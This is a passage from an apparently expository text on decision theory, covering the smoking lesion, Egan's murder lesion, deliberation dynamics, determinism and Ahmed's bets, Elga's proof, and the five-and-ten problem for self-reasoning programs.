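Susan's credence in the lesion and her conditional credences together imply a credence of 0.32 that she will smoke. So if she may not have a credence in smoking, she must also give up her credence in the lesion or the conditional credences that make smoking a sign of it. Rabinowicz reads the strong thesis as removing her credence in anything that depends probabilistically on her options, which here includes the lesion. Without the 0.2 credence in the lesion, CDT's scores of −12 and −22 could not be calculated, although CDT could still rank smoking first by dominance. EDT might also still be usable. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have conditional credences without having a credence in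 the act itself, as long as the gaps in her credences could in principle be filled consistently.

### Betting on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on a familiar link between credences and bets. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 pence, a bet that pays £1 if it rains.

Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts don't reveal one's credences about them. Suppose Susan prefers smoking to abstaining by 10, and a bookmaker offers her a bet on abstaining. If the bet costs 20 and pays 35, she can buy it, abstain and gain 15, which more than makes up for not smoking. If it costs 8 and pays 14, she would gain only 6, so she declines and smokes. The ratio of price to payout, which was supposed to reveal her credence, is the same in both bets, but her decision depends on whether the net gain exceeds 10.

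Rabinowicz replies that she can count on the 15 only if she is sure she will abstain once she has bet, and even under the weak thesis she can't be sure of that. He then repairs the argument so that it doesn't require her to be certain. The offer still makes abstaining more likely, so we can't infer her earlier credence from her response to it. But the same would be true of her choices next week, which Levi allows her to predict. Rabinowicz concludes that a credence isn't always a betting rate. Hájek (2016) agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. For example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

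Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would reveal Susan's credence that she will smoke. She agrees on a price for a bet that she will smoke, without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. If she has no idea which, the agreement gives her no motive to smoke or to abstain. Suppose the bet pays 100 if she smokes, and she judges the agreement by its worst case. With a credence of 0.32, she refuses a price of 40 because buying would have an expected value of −8. She accepts only 32, at which buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever that uncertain about whether they will have to buy or sell.

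Levi has a different argument, in which Susan chooses the bet and the act together. If she prefers smoking, she loses nothing by betting that she will smoke and then smoking, even when the bet costs as much as it pays. Her betting rate for smoking is therefore 1, and if credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will smoke. But Levi also holds that an act is an option only while the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Abstaining would then no longer be an option, so a theory of rational choice would never rule out any option. Levi avoids this result by denying that Susan has probabilities for her own acts.

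Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that an agent who can choose both together has no such doubt, and that someone who considers the bet alone isn't deliberating about the act.

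Hájek replies that someone who is certain she won't do something may still be able to do it, and this reply doesn't depend on how the bets work. For example, he is sure he won't order a shot of petrol with his dinner, but he could. In that ordinary sense, Susan could abstain however sure she is that she will smoke, and she can still use a decision theory to judge whether abstaining would be a mistake.

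### Whether act probabilities have a use

Levi calls act probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because an agent can't use them to calculate the expected value of her options. By 2007 he was not claiming that they are incoherent.

Giving up credences about one's own choices while deliberating causes problems. Suppose that on Monday Susan thinks she is 32 per cent likely to smoke on Tuesday. When she starts deliberating on Tuesday, she has to drop that credence, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. Hájek points out that this breaks the usual rule that people should change their credences only in response to evidence. She also has to drop some credences about other people. If she believes that her husband will worry if and only if she smokes, she can't have a credence that he will worry either.

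Rabinowicz adds that act probabilities can be useful. An agent can save time by not thinking much about unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose, and changes in these probabilities explain why people waver in cases like Death in Damascus.

Liu and Price (2018) argue in *Deliberation and Prediction* that the disagreement is largely about terminology or about which model one uses. They have a point, because Levi wants probabilities that could determine Susan's bets and expected values, while Hájek mainly wants probabilities that record her uncertainty, which they can do even if they never determine a bet.

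### Price's account of the agent's standpoint

Even if Susan may have these credences, EDT tells her to abstain only if smoking is evidence of the lesion *for her*. Huw Price denies that it is. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he says that a smoker who treats her choice as a sign of the lesion makes a mistake about probability, not about how to decide. From her own standpoint, the lesion is equally probable whether or not she smokes. If he is right, EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke.

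Price thinks a rational agent should follow the evidence even where causal reasoning seems to recommend something else, so he isn't simply defending CDT under another name. In one of his examples, God offers a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for correctly calling heads or $50 for correctly calling tails. Satan, who can see the future, then reveals that the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time when this player bets. Calling heads now has an expected return of $1, and calling tails $49.50. Price would call tails, although the coin is fair and betting doesn't affect how it lands.

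He separates Susan's problem from Newcomb's by imagining that people are assigned to their acts at random. People assigned to abstain would have the lesion as often as people assigned to smoke, so he recommends smoking. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is a seer who foresees even the random assignment, people assigned to take one box would be much richer than people assigned to take both, so he recommends taking one box. A more realistic predictor couldn't foresee a random assignment, so by the same test a player who faces that predictor should take both boxes.

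David Lewis held that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowing about it should guide a person's credences. Price proposes a similar account of causation, on which it should guide credences about what would follow from one's acts. If taking one box is evidence for the million from the player's own standpoint, he would say that the contents of the box depend causally on her choice. Anyone who prefers the ordinary meaning of "cause" can keep it, but should then accept that CDT goes wrong in this case.

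### Does this follow from being an agent?

Price needs Susan's credences about the lesion to match those of someone whose act a random device has chosen, and he recognises that he has to justify this. One option is to treat it as a basic fact about agency. Price credits this idea to Frank Ramsey, who called a person's present action "the only ultimate contingency", and reads him as saying that agents regard their free acts as having no outside causes. For Susan, though, that means assuming free will in the sense that contradicts her story. Hitchcock has suggested treating it as a kind of fiction, which avoids the contradiction but doesn't change the evidence. If half of the smokers with Susan's information have the lesion, she needs a reason to think she is different from them.

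The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction does not establish the conclusion Price wants, that smoking is not a sign of the lesion for Susan. If the thesis is right, she has no credence that she will smoke. But if she regarded smoking as a sign of the lesion and also kept her credence of 0.2 in the lesion, she could calculate the missing credence from the formula above. She therefore has to give up one of the two, and she could just as well give up the 0.2 and go on regarding smoking as a sign.

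Price prefers to start from the agent's special authority about what she is going to do. In his view, this authority overrides other people's predictions, so while she deliberates she has, in an important sense, no beliefs or credences about her act. Hájek draws the opposite conclusion, since someone with special authority on a subject has more reason than others to hold a credence about it. He draws on Joyce, who thinks an agent's decision gives her evidence about her act that trumps the evidence onlookers have. In any case, Susan's authority covers her act but not its causes, so she may know better than anyone that she is about to smoke without knowing why.

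The tickle defence would give Price his result if Susan knew all the motives through which the lesion works. If some are hidden from her, Price is assuming the independence he was supposed to explain.

### Acts that survive the decision to perform them

Jeffrey uses the agent's predictions differently, to test whether an act is ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if she would still prefer it after deciding on it.

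Joyce states a causal version. Let U(B || A) be the causal expected utility that she would assign to B once she had irrevocably decided on A. Then A is ratifiable if

U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A) for every alternative B

For Susan, only smoking is ratifiable, because it scores 10 more than abstaining whichever act she has decided on. An evidential decision theorist who accepts only ratifiable acts can therefore agree that she should smoke, provided that changing her mind wouldn't be further evidence about the lesion.

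Ratifiability doesn't always lead to an attractive choice. In an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon with great predictive powers has filled a red box and a green box according to its forecast. A transparent box holds £100 whatever the forecast.

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
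| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Someone who decides on the red box will expect £130 in the green box, and someone who decides on green will expect more money in either of the other boxes, so only the transparent box is ratifiable. Yet a player who takes the red box can expect £120, because the demon will almost certainly have predicted that choice.

### Revising act probabilities while deliberating

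Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, from which Huttegger started, follows the agent before she has decided, as her act probabilities rise and fall with the acts' causal scores. One rule for revising them is

new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / average U

where the average weights each act's score by its current probability, and all the scores are positive. (Adding the same amount to every score can make them so.) Deliberation ends when another round would change nothing.

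In the three-box case, suppose that her credence in each forecast always matches her credence in the corresponding act. If she starts with equal credences, she ends up two-thirds likely to take red, one-third likely to take green, and certain not to take the transparent box. Red and green then each score £110, so she has no reason to move towards either.

### Egan's murder lesion

Egan's companion case to the smoking lesion has this kind of instability. In the form that Joyce gives it, an assassin has her gun trained on King Alfred. Killing him would bring in a golden age, worth 10, but if she shoots and misses, he will have her tortured, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a lesion that makes their hands tremble, so that they always miss, and 70 per cent of them have the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion always hit, but only 10 per cent of them shoot.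 The assassin knows all this, and doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Before she deliberates, her credences are:

- P(shoot) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28
- P(lesion | shoot) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75
- P(lesion | refrain) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125

CDT uses her present credence in the lesion, so it scores shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. That beats refraining, and she begins to favour shooting. But the more likely she thinks she is to shoot, the more likely she thinks it is that she has the lesion and will miss. If *p* is her credence that she will shoot, and shooting remains as strong a sign of the lesion as it was at the start, then:

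- P(lesion) = 0.75*p* + 0.125(1 − *p*)
- U(shoot) = 10 − 20 × P(lesion) = 7.5 − 12.5*p*

The score for shooting reaches 0 when *p* is 0.6. She moves towards shooting when *p* is lower than that and away from it when *p* is higher. Under Skyrms's rule, with 20 added to each score, her credence rises from 0.28 to about 0.32 in one round and approaches 0.6 over later rounds.

The same calculation for Susan has a different result:

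| Credence in shooting or smoking | Shoot | Refrain | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.28 | 4 | 0 | −10.5 | −20.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −22.5 | −32.5 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | −37.5 | −47.5 |

As Susan becomes surer that she will smoke, the expected utility of both acts falls, but smoking stays 10 units better because her lesion gives her cancer whether or not she smokes. The assassin's lesion does harm only if she shoots, so evidence about it can change which act is better.

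Neither of the assassin's acts is ratifiable. If she decides to shoot, she expects shooting to score −5 and would rather refrain. If she decides to refrain, she expects that shooting would score 7.5, so she would rather shoot. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If deciding to toss it tells her nothing about the lesion, shooting outright scores 4 and the coin toss only 2, so she would rather shoot.

### Egan's conclusion and Joyce's rejection of it

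Egan concludes that CDT requires the assassin to shoot, and that only refraining is rational. If he is right, CDT is false. EDT gives the verdict he wants here, since it assigns −5 to shooting and 0 to refraining. But in its plain form it also implies that Susan should abstain, which he finds clearly wrong. So neither theory, in its simplest form, gives the verdict he accepts in both lesion cases.

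Joyce rejects both of Egan's claims. He says CDT tells an agent to *evaluate* her acts by her present credences, but it doesn't follow that she should act on the result immediately. She should first consider all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. Here that includes her preference for shooting, which she can notice. The evaluation must also be consistent with her believing that she will do what scores best. At the start it isn't, because she ranks shooting first but thinks she is only 28 per cent likely to shoot.

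She meets both conditions only when her credence in the lesion is 0.5 and the two acts score the same. Joyce concludes that CDT requires her to reason her way to this balance point, where she may rationally do either, and so never requires her to shoot.

This is a fair defence of CDT, at least against the charge that it requires her to act on a score she knows will change. It won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition, because Joyce still permits her to shoot.

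### Two ways to update, and two views of free will

The balance point of 0.6 assumes that shooting remains an equally strong sign of the lesion as the assassin's plans change. Joyce calls this *free* updating. Under *constrained* updating, she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot:

| | At the start | Balance, free | Balance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(shoot) | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
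| P(lesion) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(shoot), given the lesion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| P(shoot), given no lesion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P(lesion), given shooting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| P(lesion), given refraining | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

An assassin who updates freely thinks that if she is unusually inclined to shoot, she would be so inclined with or without the lesion. Joyce connects this with a *libertarian* view of free will, on which the lesion doesn't limit what she can choose. An assassin who updates in the constrained way thinks she is a typical case, and that if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is still only 10 per cent, however keen she feels. Joyce connects this with *compatibilism*, the view that an act can be free even though it has causes. He leans towards constrained updating but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

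The choice between 0.4 and 0.6 affects how much Joyce can concede to Egan. Joyce says the assassin will end up leaning towards refraining, which partly explains Egan's intuition. That is true at 0.4, but at 0.6 she leans towards shooting.

Constrained updating also gives an odd result for Susan. People with the lesion smoke 80 per cent of the time, so her credence that she will smoke can't go above 0.8, and it can reach 0.8 only if she is certain that she has the lesion. Smoking always scores higher than not smoking, so deliberation raises her credence to that limit. Smoking is still better by 10, at −80 against −90, but she has become certain that she has the lesion even though half of the smokers in the original table don't have it. Free updating makes her certain that she will smoke and gives her a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, which is what the table supports.

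### What to do at the balance point

At the balance point both of the assassin's acts score 0, but she still has to do one of them. Joyce says she *picks* one without judging it to be better. Her act probabilities now measure how strongly she is drawn to each act, and are no longer straightforward forecasts. Frank Arntzenius builds a causal theory on the same sort of deliberation. As Hájek describes it, ending deliberation with these probabilities is itself a "mixed" decision. Egan, by contrast, thinks she should definitely refrain.

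One objection to picking is that she will regret whatever she picks. Under free updating, if she decides to shoot, she expects to do 5 worse than if she refrained, and if she decides to refrain, she expects to do 7.5 worse than if she shot. She has more to regret if she refrains, so these figures don't support Egan.

Joyce accepts that the agent will regret her choice but denies that this makes it irrational, because she would regret every option. He adds that if the way she picks is only correlated with the lesion, perhaps through a common cause, what she learns from her pick is irrelevant to what she should do.

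That last claim is hard to accept. Suppose she picks shooting and has a moment before she pulls the trigger. Her credence that she has the lesion is now at least 0.75, and the lesion would make her miss. Joyce's own condition requires her to use this evidence about what the shot would cause. If she can still stop, she should deliberate again, and she will return to the balance point. So picking can settle the matter only if she can't or doesn't reconsider.

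## Judging what a deterministic agent could have done

An assassin who has decided to shoot can reconsider only if she could still do something else, and determinism makes that doubtful. If the past and the laws of nature already fix what Susan will do, she can't both be able to smoke and be able to abstain, because only one of those acts can happen. CDT compares the two acts while holding fixed whether she has the lesion. An objector can reply that if Susan had chosen differently, something in her past would have had to be different too, and that it may have been the lesion.

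### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this worry its best-known form, which he called the consequence argument:

- If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything that people do now.
- Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
- Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
- Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about what they do now.

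The argument depends on the principle that people who have no choice about certain facts also have no choice about what those facts entail. If the argument works, a deterministic Susan has no choice about smoking, and it is hard to see what a decision theory could advise her to do.

David Lewis answered in a 1981 paper, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* He supposes that he didn't raise his hand, that the past and the laws determined this, and that he was nevertheless able to raise it. He accepts that if he had raised it, some event would have broken a law. But this could mean either of two things:

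- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, an event would have broken a law.
- He was able to do something that would itself have broken a law, or would have caused an event that did.

Someone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism needs only the weaker claim. In Lewis's account, if he had raised his hand, a small "miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, would have broken a law shortly before the act, but raising his hand would not have caused it. If the stronger claim were true, he would have an incredible power, like the ability to throw a stone faster than light.

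CDT can use this to compare smoking with abstaining. Suppose Susan has the lesion and her past determines that she will smoke. The most similar world where she abstains matches the actual world until a neuron misfires just before she chooses, so she still has the lesion. She scores −90 there instead of −80. This miracle doesn't distort the calculation, because nothing she cares about depends on whether it happens.

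### How far the objection reaches

We can make sense of Susan abstaining with the lesion without supposing a miracle. Of the thousand people in the original table, 40 have the lesion and abstain, and 160 smoke without it. The lesion only raises the probability of smoking, so it can't determine her choice by itself.

If determinism is true, the lesion and everything else in the agent's past together settle whether she smokes. A different choice would then require something to have been different, but that could be her upbringing or how she slept last night rather than the lesion. Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, argues that an agent who is sure of determinism still can't consistently deliberate. In his argument, an agent should prefer act A to act B if A is better given the actual background facts K. But if K determines that she does A, then B together with K is impossible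 and has no value to compare.

That follows only if K includes the whole past. Susan's payoffs depend on whether she has the lesion, gets cancer and smokes, so she can leave the rest of the past out of K. Both acts then have values.

The objection is more serious if the correlation is perfect. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. EDT now assigns −80 to smoking and −5 to abstaining. CDT still assigns −12 and −22, but those figures depend partly on people who smoke without the lesion and people who abstain with it, none of whom exist. Susan might be the first exception if the perfect record is just a long run of data, but she can't be if she is certain that the lesion and the laws of nature together guarantee smoking.

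### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed built a case in which this matters for the payoffs. Ahmed's book calls the agent Alice. She believes that her choice is free and that the past determines it. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

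*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a more exact version, in which the agent takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand.

Alice can't influence the distant past, so CDT uses the same credence in P for both bets. If that credence is *p*, the scores are:

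- U(Bet 1) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- U(Bet 2) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 scores 9 higher than Bet 2 whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains 1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at +1, and recommends Bet 2. A bookmaker could offer the game repeatedly to a follower of CDT and win a dollar each time.

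One might object that CDT should consider only the two outcomes that can occur, and would then recommend Bet 2 as well. Ahmed replies that CDT cannot exclude the other two. Alice gives P some credence before she chooses. Because P is about the distant past, CDT treats it as unaffected by her choice, so it must give some weight to the outcome in which she takes Bet 1 and wins 10.

She could win that 10 only through one of Lewis's miracles. Such a miracle was harmless in Susan's calculation, but here the agent is betting on one. Ahmed points out that Bet 1 amounts to staking $1 at ten to one that something will break the laws of nature in the next five minutes.

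Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has the same structure, and many philosophers still take both boxes. Ahmed considers his case stronger because many sensible people believe in determinism, while only a very strange person would believe in a perfect predictor. He reports that everyone he tried his case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

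He also offers a version for people who reject determinism. Suppose some proposition Q about the distant past has a probability of 0.2 if Alice takes Bet 1 and 0.8 if she takes Bet 2. If Q is true, Bet 1 pays 3 and Bet 2 pays 1. If Q is false, Bet 1 pays −1 and Bet 2 pays −3. CDT recommends Bet 1, which pays 2 more whether or not Q is true, although its expected return given that she takes it is −0.2, compared with 0.2 for Bet 2.

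This version is much less persuasive. All four outcomes can now occur, as they can for Susan, so a causal decision theorist who tells Susan to smoke can take Bet 1 for the same reason. The original bet is harder to dismiss because the outcomes that make Bet 1 look good are impossible.

### Whether Alice has a decision to make

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) discusses Joyce's reply that Alice isn't making a genuine decision. On this view, if every state in a problem allows only one act, then whatever she does, she "could not have done otherwise", so she couldn't have done better. She can try to find out which act it will be, but she would be predicting her act rather than deciding on it.

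Joyce wants to allow that people in a deterministic world can still have some decisions to make. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", and each is compatible with either act. She would have no decision only if she used states like "rain, and the laws determine that I take an umbrella". Susan can use "lesion" and "no lesion", so she has a decision too. Alice can't use such coarse states, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

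Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that caring about a deterministic fact should stop someone from having a choice. They also describe a case with three acts in which each state rules out one act and leaves two open:

| | State rules out act A | State rules out act B | State rules out act C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent has a choice in every state, so by Joyce's standard she has a decision to make. If she is confident that the first state is actual, CDT recommends act A because A would yield 100 in that state. But she can do A only in the other two states, where it yields nothing, while acts B and C always yield 10. It would be equally absurd to tell her to do A or to say that decision theory has no advice for her.

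### Accepting Bet 1

A causal decision theorist could take Bet 1 and explain away the contrary intuition. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow offers a general explanation of this kind. Suppose that two boxes hold the same amount: $100 each if a predictor foresaw that the player would take the left one, and $10 each if it foresaw that she would take the right one. The prediction is certain to be correct. Under EDT, she should be willing to pay up to $90 for the left box. Gallow thinks this confuses control over what she should *believe* about the money with control over the money. A friend who could see into the boxes would see no reason to prefer either, and would think she was wasting her $90.

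Gallow applies the lesson to foreknowledge, which is knowledge of the future that future events cause. There are two presents under the tree, one for a child and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other coal. An oracle tells the child that the present she will put a sticker on contains the toy. Santa has already wrapped both presents, so the sticker can't change what is inside, even if she is tempted to put it on her own. Gallow concludes that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT.

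The explanation works less well for Alice. A friend who knows the laws and the whole past would know that P is true. By Gallow's test, he should see that Bet 1 would pay her 10 and Bet 2 only 1. But he also knows that she will take Bet 2, and that nothing compatible with what he knows would bring her the 10. Gallow's friend can recommend the cheaper box knowing that the player could take it and find the money there, whereas Alice's friend would be recommending Bet 1 knowing that she won't take it.

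### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson's *Selective Causal Decision Theory* modifies CDT by having an agent ignore any combination of act and state that she knows would break a law. They argue that trying to bring about something the laws forbid is wishful thinking. For each act, the agent rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, then calculates expected utility as CDT does.

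Alice takes Bet 2, which scores +1 because it is compatible only with P being true, over Bet 1, which scores −1 because it is compatible only with P being false. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem and in Susan's problem, the agent doesn't know of any combination that would break a law, so the theory gives the same advice as CDT, and Susan smokes.

But if the lesion and the laws together guarantee that Susan smokes, and the lesion's absence guarantees that she abstains, the selective theory leaves out two of her four outcomes. Smoking then scores −80 and abstaining −5, so she should abstain. A tiny change in her credences can reverse this advice. If the theory leaves out only outcomes she is certain are impossible, and she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, the scores return to CDT's −12 for smoking and −22 for abstaining, so she should smoke.

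Sandgren and Williamson suggest that this kind of jump may be justified, because a small change in credence can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and a merely unlikely one. Alternatively, an agent could leave out an outcome once she is confident enough that it would break a law, but this moves the jump from certainty to the confidence threshold. They don't settle the matter. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the theory handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it can recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, as the theory's inventors hoped.

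### Using EDT when the past settles the act

Kment makes a larger change in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where he argues against CDT's usual slogan that people should choose the act with the best effects. Suppose pressing your button would improve the world, but if you don't press it, Mary will press hers a little later. Pressing yours would cause the improvement and not pressing wouldn't, but you have no reason to press, because the world will improve either way.

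Kment instead tells agents to hold fixed every fact that their decision doesn't causally affect, and to evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with those facts. For Alice, one such fact is that, given the actual laws, P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. If she follows CDT, she ignores this fact when she gives weight to the possibility of raising her hand and winning 10.

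Under the resulting theory, an agent should evaluate an act by EDT on the assumption that it is determined by facts it doesn't affect, and by CDT on the assumption that it isn't. The act's final score is the average of the two evaluations, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is.

This gets Alice's bet right, but it has a striking consequence for Susan:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
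| Susan is certain that unaffected facts determine her act | −37.5 | −10 |
| Susan is certain that they leave both acts open | −12 | −22 |

If Susan believes in determinism, she should abstain, and if she thinks her neurons are random enough to leave both acts open, she should smoke. It seems strange that her choice should depend on this when the lesion, the statistics and the payoffs are the same in both cases. Kment accepts that his theory also departs from CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he rejects the dominance principle that CDT relies on there. Someone who finds it obvious that Susan should smoke will probably prefer the selective theory, on which she should smoke unless the lesion itself guarantees what she does.

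### A bet on the laws

A causal decision theorist could also attribute the problem to Lewis's miracles. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) discusses another of Ahmed's cases, in which a scientist is almost certain that a set of deterministic laws, L, is true. She must endorse or deny L at the end of a paper, and she cares only about asserting the truth, so she should obviously endorse it.

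The usual version of CDT permits the agent to deny L. Suppose L is true and determines that she endorses it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and her denial would have been correct. Now suppose L is true and determines that she denies it. If she had endorsed L, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and her endorsement would have been wrong. So denying L never looks worse than endorsing it, however much evidence she has for L.

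The philosopher Cian Dorr thinks that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, there would have been no miracle. The laws would have been the same, and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that a version of CDT based on this view recommends the choices Ahmed prefers. Under this version, Alice takes Bet 2, because if she raised her hand, the past would have been one that made her raise it.

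Kment shows that the problem returns if the proposition is reworded slightly. The new proposition is that the laws, applied to a full description of yesterday's actual state, produce a lowered hand. Its truth depends only on the laws, so a theory that holds the laws fixed will use the same credence in it for both bets and will again recommend Bet 1.

Williamson and Sandgren suggest holding both the past and the laws fixed, at least for the bet on the laws. This requires *impossible worlds*, which have the same past and deterministic laws but in which the agent does something else. The nearest such world is the one with the least impossibility beyond her different act. If L is true, it is still true in the nearest world where the scientist endorses it, so endorsing wins. Williamson and Sandgren leave bets like Alice's to the selective theory.

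### Elga's proof

*Decision-making under determinism* raises a general difficulty. CDT requires agents to hold fixed whatever they can't causally control, which seems to include both the past and the laws. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a very wide class of theories can't hold both fixed. His proof covers every theory that scores an act by averaging the values of the possibilities, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does the act, including EDT and the best-known versions of CDT.

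Let D say that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent's credence in D is above 0.5. She can raise her hand or keep it down. Elga considers two sets of payoffs:

- In *Betting on the laws*, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. Getting this right is worth 1. She should raise it.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She receives a large prize if H is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. By the reasoning that supports taking both boxes, she should keep it down.

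P-up stands for her probabilities supposing she raises her hand, and P-down for her probabilities supposing she doesn't. The advice about the laws requires P-up(D) to be greater than P-down(not D). The advice about the past has to hold however large the prize is, so P-up(H) can't be greater than P-down(H).

If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. Putting these together gives

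P-up(D) ≤ P-up(H) ≤ P-down(H) ≤ P-down(not D) < P-up(D)

which is impossible, because it makes P-up(D) smaller than itself.

So a causal decision theorist has to give up one of the two pieces of advice or stop scoring acts in this way. Dorr's view, the selective theory and Kment's theory all give up the advice about the past. On Joyce's reply, dominance reasoning would not apply to this sort of decision. Elga sees drawbacks in every option and doesn't choose between them. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) tries to avoid this choice by treating the laws as a kind of predictor, so that the agent's credences about them shift as she decides. Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist must start both problems from the same credences and transform them by counterfactual supposition.

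The proof rules out the simple justification for smoking, that Susan may hold fixed everything she can't influence, since in a deterministic world holding all of that fixed would leave her only one act. It doesn't show that she shouldn't smoke in the ordinary case, where her payoffs don't depend on the laws or on the complete state of the world in 1900.

### The five-and-ten problem

Alice doesn't know enough physics to work out which bet she will take. A program that can read its own source code may be able to work out what it will do, which causes a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

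A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. It chooses by looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*."

The program takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. It ends up taking the five, even though this rule looks foolproof.

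The trouble comes from the meaning of "if". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. For a program that doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get 0" is therefore true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million". Let S be the statement "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The program can now reason as follows:

- Suppose there is a proof of S that I will find.
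- Then I will take the five, since 5 is greater than 0.
- Taking the five pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
- I won't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well.
- So if S has such a proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. If the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five. S is true because the program never takes the ten, and it never takes the ten because it proved S, so it has made no logical mistake.

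The program needed a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen if it took the ten. Instead, it used a claim that is true only because it doesn't take the ten. Susan would make the same mistake if she proved that she would abstain, inferred that "if I smoke, the sun will explode" is true, and gave that as her reason for abstaining.

### Remedies for the program

One remedy, called playing chicken with the universe, has the program look for a proof that it won't take a particular bill before it compares payoffs. If it finds one, it takes that bill immediately. This blocks the argument for S. The program can prove that taking the ten pays 10, so a proof that taking the ten pays 0 would also prove that it doesn't take the ten. The program would then take the ten, making that conclusion false. If its axioms prove only truths, there is no proof within its search range that taking the ten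 pays 0.

A program with limited time must search through longer proofs about its own acts than about payoffs, or it could still find a proof of S. Longer proofs about its acts always exist, since anyone can prove what a program that halts will do by running it to the end. Absurd statements about the bill it leaves behind are still true, but the program stops searching before it finds proofs of them. An idealised version of the program has an oracle that reports whether a statement has any proof at all, but no computer could do this in general.

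The program could instead take a random bill occasionally, as Demski's robots do, so that it can never prove which one it will take. This works here because the ten is worth 10 no matter why the program takes it. But an act that happens only by accident can look worse than it is, as taking the $100 did to the agent who did so only when a cosmic ray struck. Replacing proofs with a logical inductor has a similar limit.

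A more ambitious remedy is a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, which would describe what would happen if a program gave an output that it mathematically can't give. FDT still lacks a general method for this. Williamson and Sandgren take a similar approach using impossible worlds. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Nolan's view that a world where every statement is true is very unlike ours, while a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close. Likewise, a world where the program takes the ten and gets 10 ought to be closer than one where it takes the ten and gets 0.

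That is surely the right verdict, but we reach it because we know what the environment does with a bill. When other parts of the world also depend on the program's output, someone has to decide which parts change with it, and "as little impossibility as possible" is too vague to settle that.

### Deterministic twins

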